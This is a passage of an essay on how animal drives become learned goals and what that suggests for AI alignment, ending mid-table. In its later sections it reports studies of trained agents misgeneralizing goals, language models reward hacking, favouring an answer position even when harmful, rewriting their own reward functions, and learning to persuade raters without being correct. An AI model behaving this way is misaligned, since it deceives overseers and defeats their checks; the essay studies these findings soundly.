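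Later experiments measured how strong the drive was. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reported that rats receiving no current pressed a pedal about five times an hour or less once they had explored the box. With an electrode in the most effective place, they pressed up to 7,000 times an hour. In another test, rats had to cross a floor that gave them increasingly painful shocks. Well-fed rats endured far more pain to reach the stimulation than rats deprived of food for 24 hours endured to reach a meal.

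Olds suggested that the current excites cells that normally respond to rewards such as food. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* supports this. Stimulating a part of the brain involved in feeding made rats eat, and every rat that ate in response to the current also worked hard to turn it on. Going without food often made them work harder. In more recent experiments described in *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* (Pallikaras and Shizgal, 2022), rodents work vigorously for light that activates only their dopamine neurons, though researchers still disagree about how the brain combines different reward signals. The animals' effort shows that they want the stimulation, but not necessarily that they enjoy it.

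*Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* summarises a series of studies in which rats that could choose between food and brain stimulation chose stimulation even when this led to starvation. In *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) studied how hungry rats' work for food changed when the rats could also stimulate their own brains.

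The same paper presents its own experiment as refuting the idea that stimulation overrides the need to eat. Rats stimulated continuously for up to six weeks lost weight at first, but their weight stabilised within three weeks and then rose. However, the current continued whether or not they ate, so they never had to choose between stimulation and food. The experiment shows that stimulation does not itself stop a rat from eating, but not whether a rat would leave the lever to eat if that meant losing the stimulation.

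### Three kinds of failure

The insects and the rats went wrong in different ways. The insects' surroundings changed, so that polarised light no longer always meant water. An insect with a better test for water, perhaps one that also checked whether the surface was wet, could have avoided the road. In the rats, the current triggered the drive directly, without the benefit that normally comes with it. Sharper senses would not have helped them, because they were not mistaking the lever for food. Some cases combine both problems. A calorie-free sweetener is new to the surroundings, and it also supplies the taste that the drive rewards without the usual energy.

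Other drives cause harm even when they work as selection shaped them. When male lions take over a pride, they often kill its cubs. A lioness with young cubs does not usually mate, but she becomes ready to mate soon after losing them. Males rarely keep a pride for more than a few years, so a male that kills the cubs is likely to father more of his own. Selection can therefore favour killing cubs despite the harm to them and their mothers.

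A drive can also harm the animal that has it. The male antechinus, a small Australian marsupial, mates so intensively during one short season that stress hormones wreck his immune system and he dies. By then he may have fathered many young, and selection has favoured males that put all their energy into mating.

Fear can also harm an animal less dramatically, through false alarms. Suppose that running from a noise uses one unit of a rabbit's energy, and that staying when the noise is a fox does harm equivalent to losing 100 units. Running is then better whenever the chance of a fox is greater than 1 in 100. A rabbit with a well-adapted fear will run from the wind dozens of times for every fox it escapes. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse calls this the smoke detector principle, because people put up with false alarms from a smoke detector to avoid missing a fire. The rabbit's fear helps it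 survive but may make its life miserable.

In evolutionary terms, a drive fails when another response would have better served the animal's survival and reproduction. The drives of the insects and the starving rats fail in this sense, but those of the lion, the antechinus and the rabbit do not, even though the antechinus dies and the rabbit spends much of its life afraid.

A drive can also fail by evolution's standard without harming the creature that has it. Contraception separates sex from reproduction about as thoroughly as an electrode separates reward from food. Judged only by the number of descendants people leave, this is a serious failure of the sexual drive, yet many couples are better off for using contraception. A drive's survival value can therefore be higher or lower than its value to the creature, and evidence about one is not enough to settle the other.

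Such cases support Cicero's comparison with a stick that grew crooked, and are awkward for both of the schools he was criticising. The Stoics expected an animal's impulses to preserve it, but selection can favour an impulse that kills the animal if it leaves enough offspring. The Epicureans have a similar difficulty with the rabbit. Its fear is painful and usually unnecessary, but a calmer rabbit might die too soon to benefit from being calm.

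### When a drive deserves more trust

Drives are most trustworthy in surroundings like those in which they evolved. The infants in Clara Davis's study could safely follow their appetites because she offered them only wholesome foods. People who live among new products lack that protection, and they should be especially careful when someone profits by appealing to a drive. Roads attract mayflies by accident, but a drinks company can earn more by making its drinks sweeter.

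In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) compare such cases with targets that fail in human institutions. In a University of Bonn interview (2023), one of them describes a city that paid rat catchers for every tail they delivered. Rats without tails soon appeared in the streets, presumably because the catchers had released them to breed, and some people set up rat farms. According to the interview, pressure on a proxy need not make it useless, because other mechanisms can limit the damage. Sweetness still helps a child choose ripe fruit over unripe, even though drinks companies exploit it.

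Quick feedback also makes a drive safer. If the animal in the example learned that the calorie-free food left it hungry, it could refuse that food and still choose the sweeter of the others. It would then average 60 calories a meal, just enough to raise young. Similarly, *Trapped by habitat choice* argues that an animal that chooses a habitat by how well it does there should not fall into a trap unless it misjudges its own performance, but that traps that depend on genetically fixed preferences can last a long time.

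However, an animal can benefit from learning only if it gets a second chance. *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change* notes that some traps give an animal only one opportunity in its life to respond. A mayfly that lays all its eggs on a road and dies soon afterwards cannot correct the mistake. Slow feedback causes a milder version of this problem. A child enjoys a sweet drink immediately, but tooth decay may take years to develop, and by then the child has formed the habit.

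Satiation, the weakening of a drive once an animal has had enough, limits the harm a mistaken drive can do. Olds let rats press a lever to send current into their own brains. One rat with an electrode in the forebrain pressed about 1,000 times an hour when it had only an hour a day, but only about 1,000 times in 24 hours when it could press all day. A rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus, deeper in the brain, pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then started again. The forebrain rat gained no more from the current than the other rat, but its drive left it plenty of time to do something else.

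Drives can also check one another, but a second drive is a useful check only if it responds to a cue that is still reliable when the first drive's cue has failed. In Olds's experiment with the painful floor, the shocks eventually became strong enough to stop the rats from crossing, so pain limited a drive that hunger alone might not have limited. But *Density dependent habitat selection in response to habitat loss* reports that young reef fish settle on dead coral, which they would otherwise rarely choose, because adults of their species are there. Their attraction to other fish overrides their preference for living coral.

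These conditions make a drive more likely to bring the benefit for which selection favoured it, but they do not make that benefit worth wanting. A male lion's drive to kill cubs meets these conditions, and the cubs are worse off the more reliably it works. He lives in much the same surroundings as his ancestors, the lioness is soon ready to mate, and he stops once the cubs are dead.

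## How does a fixed drive become a learned goal, and where do the two part?

If innate drives explain learned goals, such as wanting a promotion, some process must lead from the drives to the goals. The comparison between a brain and a machine that learns from a reward function depends on what that process is. In one widely used account, the state of an animal's body makes certain outcomes rewarding, and then whatever regularly comes before those outcomes acquires value too.

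### From a bodily need to a reward

Theories of learning usually assume that food and water are rewarding without explaining why. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive their value from the body's needs. In their model, each quantity that the body regulates, such as temperature or blood sugar, has a set point, the level the body tends to maintain. Drive is the distance between the present level and the set point, and the reward from an outcome is the amount by which it reduces drive:

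reward = drive before − drive after

Suppose an animal's water level has a set point of 100, a drink adds 20, and drive is the square of the distance from the set point. At a level of 60, the drive is 40², or 1600. A drink raises the level to 80, where the drive is 20², or 400, so the reward is 1200. At a level of 95, the same drink takes the animal past its set point to 115. The drive rises from 25 to 225, so the reward is −200.

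Using squared distances makes each need independent of the others. But hungry animals lose interest in sex, so Keramati and Gutkin use a more general formula in which a severe lack of one thing makes other things less rewarding.

They also prove that an animal that maximises this kind of reward keeps its body as close as it can to its set points over time, provided it gives later rewards less weight than earlier ones. Without that condition, an animal at 60 could let its water level fall to 20 and then drink until it reached 100. It would lose 4800 and then gain 6400, for the same total of 1600 it would have earned by drinking straight away. Discounting the later gain makes this dangerous detour worse than drinking straight away.

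The proof assumes that the animal's estimate of how much an outcome will reduce its drive is right on average. Digestion is slow, so Keramati and Gutkin suppose that animals estimate the benefit of food and drink from taste and other sensations in the mouth. They cite an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not a key that sent the same amount directly to the stomach, although both routes reduced their thirst.

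An estimate based on taste can be wrong. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals seek saccharin because its taste leads them to overestimate how much it will reduce their need for energy. If the numbers in the example measured energy, a sweetener that tasted like 20 units but supplied none would give an animal at 60 a reward of 1200. The animal would still be at 60, so the next mouthful would give another 1200. Unless the animal learned to distrust the taste, it could keep collecting rewards while it starved, which is an outer alignment gap.

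### From a reward to a cue

Temporal-difference learning is a method from computer science for estimating how much reward a situation will lead to. It also matches some of what happens in brains. An essay in the magazine Asterisk notes that the responses of some dopamine neurons closely parallel the method's central quantity, the prediction error, which measures how much better or worse things turn out than expected:

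prediction error = reward + γ × value of next situation − value of this situation

new value = old value + α × prediction error

Here γ is the weight given to the future and α is the learning rate. Suppose that γ is 1, α is 0.5, and a tone always sounds just before an animal with a water level of 60 gets a drink worth 1200. The tone's value starts at 0. After the first drink the error is 1200, so the tone's value rises by half that, to 600. After the second drink the error is 600, because the animal already expected 600, and the value rises to 900. With more drinks the value approaches 1200, the error approaches zero, and learning stops.

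Now suppose a light starts to come on before the tone when the tone's value is 900. When the tone sounds, no water has arrived yet, but the animal expected nothing and is now in a situation worth 900, so the light's value rises to 450. Repeated often enough, this process could give value to things only distantly connected to water, such as the wages that pay the water bill.

An inner alignment gap can open when a cue keeps its value for a while after it stops predicting the reward. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which animals received a distinctive cue each day, followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature disappeared as the animals learned to counteract it. On the ninth day the cue came without the alcohol, and the learned response that had kept their temperature near its set point now pushed it above normal. The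 response weakened over the next few days, as the rule predicts, because the animals were still experiencing its results.

### Imprinting

Soon after hatching, goslings and chicks imprint on a suitable moving object, usually their mother, and follow it. They don't first have to learn to associate it with food or warmth. The Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz hatched goslings that followed him around, and chicks have imprinted on balls and boxes.

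The essay in Asterisk suggests that reward signals help birds to imprint. If so, a gosling may find it rewarding simply to be near the object it imprints on, while experience determines what that object is. Genes need far less information to make a gosling follow a large moving thing nearby than they would to describe a goose in detail.

Imprinting complicates the idea that newborns' behavior shows what is good for them. A gosling following Lorenz has the same drive as one following its mother, and nobody has taught it anything false. But the two birds have learned different goals, and only following the mother will lead a wild gosling to grass and away from foxes.

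### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

Under the temporal-difference rule, a cue's value changes only when the animal experiences what follows it. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, found that a bodily need can change that value without any new experience.

Researchers fitted 12 rats with tubes that delivered liquid directly into their mouths. One metal lever slid out of the wall, with a sound, just before a squirt of water three times as salty as the sea. A second lever came before sugar water, and a third was followed by nothing. The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

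After at least 50 of these lessons, Robinson and Berridge gave the rats injections that mimicked salt deficiency, which they had never experienced. The next day the levers appeared without any salt or sugar. The first time the salt lever came out, the rats went to it and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it, although they had always found that much salt disgusting. Their behaviour toward the other levers did not change. Days later, when their salt levels were normal again, the rats were much less drawn to the salt lever, even though they had not tasted the strong solution since the day of the test.

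*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* adds a term for the body's present state to the value an animal has learned. In the version that Robinson and Berridge use, the added term is the logarithm of a number κ, which is 1 in the state in which the animal was trained. If the lever's learned value is −3, it stays at −3 in that state, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. If salt deficiency raises the logarithm to 5, the lever is suddenly worth 2. (These numbers are invented.)

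Keramati and Gutkin's model may better explain why only the salt lever changed. If the lever reminds a rat of the taste of salt, the rat can work out what salt would do for it now. With the earlier numbers for salt, a dose of 20 would give a reward of −400 to a rat at its set point of 100, and 1200 to a rat at 60. The rat would need to remember only that the lever means salt, not whether salt was pleasant. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the model to sodium appetite.

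The salt experiment shows that a drive can change the value of a cue immediately, so some learned goals depend on their underlying drives much more closely than the temporal-difference rule implies. But this may not hold for everything an animal has learned. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge earlier experiments in which salt-deprived rats did not perform an action that would have earned salt until they had tasted it again while deprived.

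Robinson and Berridge call the lever's new attraction "wanting", meaning a cue's power to draw an animal toward it, not a considered desire. They distinguish this from liking, the pleasure of the reward itself, which they measure by signs such as a rat sticking out its tongue. *Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) treats wanting, liking and learning as separate components. In *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, Berridge and Robinson attribute wanting to large, robust brain systems that use dopamine, and liking to smaller, more fragile ones that do not depend on it. They think addiction is mainly an excess of wanting, which would explain how people can crave a drug they no longer enjoy.

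The salt experiment does not cleanly separate wanting from liking, because most of the rats also showed signs of pleasure at the lever once they needed salt. But if wanting can occur without liking, as it seems to in addiction, the Epicurean argument is weaker. Seeing a baby strain toward something is evidence that the baby wants it, but an observer needs separate evidence that the baby enjoys it.

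### How could genes refer to a friend?

A drive for salt can rely on the tongue, which detects salt directly, but people also care about friends and insults, which no sense organ detects.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, proposes that the brain has two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, learns from experience. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely fixed by evolution. It produces reflexes and drives, and sends reward and other training signals to the Learning Subsystem. According to the Asterisk essay, this is why squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn to deceive one another, even though the learning parts of their brains have much the same structure.

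The Steering Subsystem has its own simple senses. One part of the brainstem detects motion, threats and faces, and may be responsible for newborns' interest in face-like patterns. The essay describes a scientist who feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of a colleague whose work he admires. On Byrnes's account, the unpleasantness comes largely from the Steering Subsystem, even though it cannot detect professional standing and has no concept of a colleague. The genes that built it could not have specified which neurons would come to represent a colleague.

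Byrnes's solution is that the brain learns the connection. He proposes circuits called Thought Assessors, which learn to predict what the Steering Subsystem is about to do. The essay explains them using laughter:

1. A hardwired circuit makes a baby laugh when there are slight signs of danger but the baby is otherwise safe, as when a parent tickles it.
2. A Thought Assessor receives signals from many neurons in the Learning Subsystem and tries to predict the laugh. Connections that help the prediction grow stronger, and the others weaken.
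3. The child forms new concepts, and the Thought Assessor comes to respond to those that go with laughter, such as peekaboo and eventually jokes.
4. The Steering Subsystem receives the prediction and can respond to a joke without having any concept of one.

Byrnes thinks the brain may contain hundreds or thousands of these assessors, including one that predicts how rewarding a thought is overall.

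A Thought Assessor could also learn the wrong connection. If the only person who ever tickled a child had a beard, the assessor might learn to respond to beards. It would probably unlearn this in time, after people without beards tickled the child or the child met bearded people who didn't.

The evidence for Byrnes's account is mostly indirect. The essay cites a study that found a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, which would make sense if those regions held a large collection of specific instructions. But these regions also control breathing, body temperature and hormones, which might need many kinds of cell anyway. Songbirds provide more specific support. A young bird remembers an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times, and its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note comes closer to the remembered song.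 The bird learned that song, so this is good evidence that a brain can base a reward on learned content. It does not show that the brain does so through Thought Assessors, and the essay, though sympathetic to Byrnes, says he has not fully worked out the biology.

Other researchers, including the psychologists Elizabeth Spelke and Susan Carey, argue that humans are born with systems for representing objects, agents and number. If they are right, evolution could have attached a drive directly to the concept of an agent, and a preference for those who help others might need very little learning. The experiments in which newborns watched films of one ball pushing another up a slope fit this view, but the newborns may have been responding to simpler features of the films.

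The two views are partly compatible. Even if infants are born with a concept of an agent, nobody thinks they are born with a concept of a colleague, so an explanation like Byrnes's is still needed for much of what adults care about. Infants may also be able to learn a lot from a few simple innate abilities. The essay describes a computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012) that learns to recognise hands from a simple built-in ability to detect one thing making another move. If it also has a built-in face detector that draws its attention to the eyes, it can then work out where people are looking.

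### Agents that learned the wrong goal

Researchers have produced inner alignment gaps in trained agents. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided enemies skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

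The agent sometimes touched the coin, but mostly by accident. A later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), found that a trained agent got the coin in 59% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a program that just moved right and jumped or ducked at random.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all. This suggests that the agent was not detecting the coin and then disregarding it. In this respect it was more like a gosling that has never seen a goose than an adult who has stopped wanting sweets.

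The agent may not even have had a single learned goal, because the same reward taught its two parts different things. One part, the critic, estimated how good each situation was, and the other, the actor, chose the moves. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave high values to the end of the level and that the coin made no noticeable difference to those values. When they let the agent pass through the wall at the end, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor took the agent through it all 114 times and kept moving right.

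In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests and earned a reward only for opening them. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key made sense. When keys were plentiful, the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. People do something similar when they keep accumulating money they will never spend.

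More varied training can largely prevent the CoinRun error. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced it by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins everywhere. But in a maze game where the agent had to reach a piece of cheese in one corner, Langosco and colleagues had to vary the cheese's position over quite a large area before the agent stopped relying on it. A designer must also think to vary the right thing, and nobody could think of every difference between a training game and the world.

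Language models can make the same kind of mistake. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained models on 1,266 multiple-choice arithmetic problems in which the correct answer was always option A. The reward always went to the correct answer, but a model could earn it either by doing the arithmetic or by choosing A. They tested the models on 135 new problems with the answers in random positions. An 8-billion-parameter model from Meta's Llama family chose A 94% of the time and got 31% right, while the same model trained with shuffled answers got 82% right.

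Some models worked out the correct answer and then chose A anyway. Another language model judged that one small Qwen model did this in 66% of cases, but a stricter check of the final number in the reasoning put it at 19%, so the exact rate is uncertain. The habit of choosing A also spread beyond arithmetic. An even smaller Qwen model, asked to choose between a harmful option and an honest one, picked the harmful option 84% of the time when it was option A and never when it was option B. This was a single question, repeated 50 times, but it suggests that the model had learned to prefer a position rather than harm.

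Two larger Qwen models kept most of their accuracy, so the result is only weak evidence about the most capable systems. But size alone did not prevent the loss of accuracy, since the Llama model was larger than one of the resistant models. Further training with shuffled answers restored some models but not others, and some that recovered on arithmetic still favoured A on other subjects.

What agents learn early can affect what they learn later. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find a coloured shape in a maze. Most of the agents then learned to find a second shape. Brown and Young tested every agent with 276 pairs of objects and found surprisingly orderly preferences. They used some of an agent's choices to give each object a score, and for about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted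 which object the agent would choose more often.

After training on a second goal, agents still valued features of their first goal, even if the second lacked them. When the two goals shared a feature, agents learned much less about the second goal's new features. We would expect this from the temporal-difference rule. If an agent has learned to value crosses and now finds a red cross, the shape already predicts the reward, so there is little prediction error left for learning about red.

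Brown and Young found that shape usually influenced the agents more than colour did. Langosco and colleagues found the opposite in one of their mazes, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. In both studies, the reward did not specify which feature mattered. What the agents learned depended on the details of the network, the images and the training, much as the object a gosling follows depends on what it happens to meet.

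### Agents that learned what the reward taught

In an outer alignment gap, the reward itself is badly chosen. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent can then score highly while doing something nobody wanted, whereas an agent that learned the wrong goal scores badly on the designer's reward once its surroundings change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which AI systems were trained on people's feedback, which was meant to improve their answers. Because people rewarded answers that seemed correct, the systems got better at convincing people that they were right, but their answers were not correct more often.

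Exploiting a flaw in a reward this way is called reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) revisits a set of simple test environments for AI safety and finds that further reinforcement learning did not correct the behavior. The paper concludes that reward hacking results from training capable models on proxies, not from developers' particular training choices. A study of simple environments cannot establish that for every system, but the conclusion fits how animals with fixed drives respond to new products.

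A model that learns to cheat in small ways might learn to cheat generally. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained language models in a series of environments that were increasingly easy to exploit. Some models then rewrote their own reward functions, which no one had trained them to do. They did this in fewer than 1% of cases, but training them not to exploit the earlier environments did not eliminate the behavior. The review calls the overall evidence on reward hacking a weak positive signal, because such a sequence of environments may never arise in ordinary training.

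OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also limits how far one can generalise. It tested a version of o3-mini that had learned to reward hack and a version of GPT-4o trained on examples of reward hacking. Neither gave any misaligned answers on the study's main test, but the researchers found some misaligned behaviour in separate tests for deception. So learning to exploit a reward can affect how a model behaves elsewhere without making it broadly malicious.

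### What does evolution show?

Human evolution is a much larger case than any of these experiments, and people draw opposite lessons from it. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, but Langosco and colleagues observe that humans tend to care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have.

In *Human Values Are Contingent*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that human kindness came about through a series of accidents that AI training will not repeat. Early humans needed to predict one another, and each could use their own brain as a model of someone else's. People wince when someone else drops a rock on a toe, perhaps because the brain did not keep this imitation fully separate from the person's own feelings. An AI system does not start with a humanlike brain,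 so it has to learn about pain from the outside and can predict that a person will be hurt without caring about it.

They add that culture was equally accidental. They say Christian belief in the equality of souls helped end most slavery, and that without it humanity might not have come to oppose slavery. This is the weaker part of the argument, since other Christians used scripture to defend slavery, and nobody can test how history would have gone without that belief. Their claim about empathy is more plausible, though they admit they are guessing about how empathy evolved.

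The AI researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope think childhood is a better comparison for AI training than evolution. Selection acts on genes over many generations and never adjusts what an individual has learned. Training repeatedly adjusts the AI system itself, which is more like what a brain's reward signals do during a lifetime. Genes cannot specify a concept such as "friend", and a designer cannot point to it inside a neural network, yet most people grow up caring about their friends. Turner and Pope argue that designers have reason for hope if fairly crude drives can produce that result so often.

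Turner and Pope are right that the two comparisons are about different things. Contraception is mainly evidence of an outer gap, because selection gave humans a sexual drive that never rewarded having descendants as such. It doesn't show that people fail to learn what their drives reward. Even this outer gap was partly useful, because a reward for surviving or reproducing would come too late to teach a young animal anything, as the Asterisk essay points out. Langosco and colleagues likewise cite work in which agents with limited experience did better by the original standard when they learned from a proxy.

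Yudkowsky and Soares's point about empathy still holds despite this criticism. Childhood may reliably turn human drives into affection for friends, but an AI system would need drives that have the same effect, or some other route to the same result. Turner and Pope could reply that designers, unlike evolution, can choose a system's rewards with kindness in mind, but they would then have to say which rewards would work. The CoinRun experiments show that a correct reward is not enough, though they also show that a little variety in training can make a large difference.

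Childhood may also produce values less reliably than Turner and Pope's argument suggests. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that people's values differ widely, which is a bad sign for an engineer who needs the same result every time. Even children with similar drives, raised by the same parents, can end up wanting very different things.

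## Could built-in drives give an AI system goals worth having?

Human drives often produce adults who care about other people, and several researchers have proposed building similar drives into AI systems. They disagree about which drives to use and how much a system should learn for itself.

### A robot that starts from what mammals want

Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, imagine a household robot that cooks the family dog. The robot has correctly worked out that the dog is nutritious, but not why the family keeps it. No designer could list every such fact in advance, so Sarma and Hay favour systems that infer what people value from their behaviour, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. Such a system needs a first guess about those values, and they suggest basing it on the motivations humans share with other mammals.

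Sarma and Hay take their list of mammalian values from Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven, who study the neuroscience of emotion. The seven are seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, play, and the panic or grief that a young animal feels when it loses its mother. The circuits behind these emotions lie mostly below the cortex and are similar across mammals. Sarma and Hay think human values consist of these mammalian values, human cognition and several thousand years of culture. A designer would supply only the mammalian values. The system would use its own kind of cognition and learn about culture by observation, perhaps from all digitized literature and film.

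The robot's first guess could matter a lot, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the robot is trying to tell whether its owners love their dog or are fattening it, and that a trip to the vet is twice as likely if they love it. Each trip then doubles the odds in favour of love. A robot that starts with odds of 1 to 99 needs 14 trips to become 99% sure. With even odds it needs 7, and with odds of 9 to 1, which knowledge of how mammals form attachments might justify, it needs only 4. Sarma and Hay argue more generally that a system which acts while it learns will do less damage if it can learn from fewer examples. But if the robot starts by giving the truth odds of zero, no number of trips will correct it.

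The proposal is mainly meant to narrow the outer alignment gap between the designer's wishes and the reward function. It leaves open whether the system would learn to pursue the values it had inferred. It is also unclear whether the mammalian values are meant to describe the people the robot serves or to motivate the robot. The difference matters because a robot should know that its owners can fly into a rage but should not have a rage system of its own. Sarma and Hay mostly mean the list as a description, yet they also write of a system built around "a core mammalian goal structure". Mammalian drives can be harmful, as when a male lion kills another male's cubs.

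Proponents of built-in drives hope that shared drives could help a system resolve human conflicts. If one friend wants Indian food because she likes spice and another wants Italian because he likes noodles, both might be happy with Thai. This works when people's underlying desires differ, but two people who want to win the same election conflict because their underlying desire is the same.

Sarma and Hay report no experiment, but they suggest that researchers use inverse reinforcement learning to infer values from videos of people and of other mammals, then compare the two. This would test whether humans and other mammals want similar things. To find out whether the mammalian first guess makes a system safer, researchers would have to give it to some systems and not to others.

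### Obedience, empathy and maternal instincts

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and Meta's former chief AI scientist, proposes building drives into AI systems. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he describes a fixed module that scores how bad the system's current state is, much as pain and hunger do in an animal. A second module learns to predict those scores, and the system uses the predictions to plan actions that should keep the scores low. In August 2025 he named empathy and submission to humans as objectives to hardwire, and compared them to animal instincts.

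LeCun's design could narrow the inner alignment gap between the reward and the learned goal. The CoinRun agent learned to run to the right because that had always led to the coin. An agent that checked each plan against a fixed score for coins would depend less on such habits, although it would still rely on learned predictions, which could be wrong.

The outer gap remains wide because someone has to write a rule that scores empathy. Genes cannot refer directly to a friend, and programmers have much the same difficulty. Submission is no easier to define, since people give conflicting orders. It can also conflict with empathy, as when a system is told to hurt someone. LeCun has described how such a system might work but has not shown that it would behave well.

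Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, doubts that people could keep more intelligent AI systems submissive. He expects such systems to want to survive and gain control, because both help with almost any other goal. In August 2025, and again in 2026, he proposed giving them maternal instincts instead. He says a mother and her baby are the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. Care for people would be built in, and the system would presumably learn how to look after them. Hinton admits that he does not know how to build this, so no one can yet test the proposal or tell which of the two alignment gaps it would close.

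The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that computers lack the biology of care. In mammals, as Sarma and Hay describe, caring for the young involves the hypothalamus and the hormone oxytocin. One reply is that this biology makes the welfare of the young matter to the mother's choices, and a designer might get the same result by other means. Another is that a system that reliably looked after people would keep them safe even if it felt nothing. Thagard's objection is therefore stronger against the claim that an AI system would love people than against the claim that it would protect them. But Hinton still needs to explain what matters in maternal care if the hormones do not.

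Mothers are also a less reassuring example than they seem. A baby controls its mother only because natural selection has shaped her to respond to its cries, and a similar drive leads some birds to feed the cuckoo chick that threw out their own eggs. A mother favors her own children, so a system that treated one country's citizens as its children might be dangerous to everyone else. Good mothers also constantly overrule their babies, for example by keeping sugar from them. They expect the child to grow up and decide for itself, but people would never outgrow a system that was permanently more intelligent than they were.

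### Drives that can be satisfied

A reward function that always gives more points for more of something encourages an agent to go to extremes. Bodily needs are different, because too much water is bad for an animal, as is too little. Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher, argues that AI systems should have several bounded objectives of this kind at once. The designer would build in the target levels, and the system would learn how to stay near them. This addresses the outer gap, since people rarely want as much as possible of one thing at the expense of everything else.

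In *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, Pihlakas (2024) presents a set of tests for these abilities in simple grid worlds, where agents must balance several objectives and consider other agents. He thinks earlier safety tests left out findings from biology and economics about human needs.

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave language models long-running tasks based on the same ideas, with simplified descriptions of the surroundings. Some tasks required a model to keep quantities near a target, and others to balance objectives that had no upper limit. The models occasionally switched to increasing a single quantity without limit, even where too much of it was undesirable.

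The language models' failures are evidence of the problem Pihlakas wants to solve, but they do not show whether his solution would work, because these models were not built with bounded drives. The failures do suggest that describing a target to a model is an unreliable substitute for giving it a drive that is satisfied once the target is reached.

Bounded drives can still cause problems. An agent that wants exactly 100 litres of water has no use for the next litre, but it might still take over a reservoir to make sure it never has less. A drive can also be bounded and have a bad goal, as when a male lion kills another male's cubs and stops once they are dead.

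### Agents that share a partner's hunger

Two studies of simulated agents come closer to testing a social drive. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) begins with agents rewarded for moving their own bodily state closer to its set point, as in Keramati and Gutkin's model. The researchers then let a partner's bodily state affect the agent's own.

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) extends the work to agents that move around. In one grid, the partner is trapped on the left side and depends on the other agent for food. In another environment, both agents can move, but at each step each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of an accident that drops its energy to −0.7 and leaves it unable to move until its partner feeds it. The episode ends if either agent's energy falls below −1. The agents learned to help when a partner's distress affected their own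 well-being, but not when they could only observe it.

The researchers also asked whether an agent could work out what its partner was feeling. Each agent displayed an expression that depended on its internal state. Because it knew its own state, it learned to read its own expressions, and then used the same skill on its partner's.

These experiments are good evidence that a built-in concern for another agent can produce helpful behaviour without a specific reward for helping. But their setup strongly favoured that result. The two agents had the same kind of body, so each could reliably interpret the other's expressions from its own, and feeding the partner was the obvious way to relieve the shared distress. A person who finds someone's suffering unpleasant can relieve that feeling in other ways, such as looking away. An agent that read expressions might also learn to change its partner's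 expression without relieving the partner's hunger.

### What sympathy would do by itself

Steven Byrnes has the most detailed proposal. He divides the brain into a Steering Subsystem and a Learning Subsystem. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he treats the brain's innate drives as a reward function with dozens of parts, and argues that understanding the social ones could help people design safe AI. He takes this up in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026).

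Byrnes imagines that researchers have discovered how the human cortex produces intelligence and have built an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can learn almost anything a person can. The AGI pursues its reward ruthlessly. Other groups are at most a year or two behind the researchers, who ask Byrnes what reward function to write. He says the proposal is irrelevant if these assumptions are wrong.

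He describes four social drives, which differ in whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about the agent.

| | Response to the other person's feelings in general | Response to the other person's feelings about the agent |
|---|---|---|
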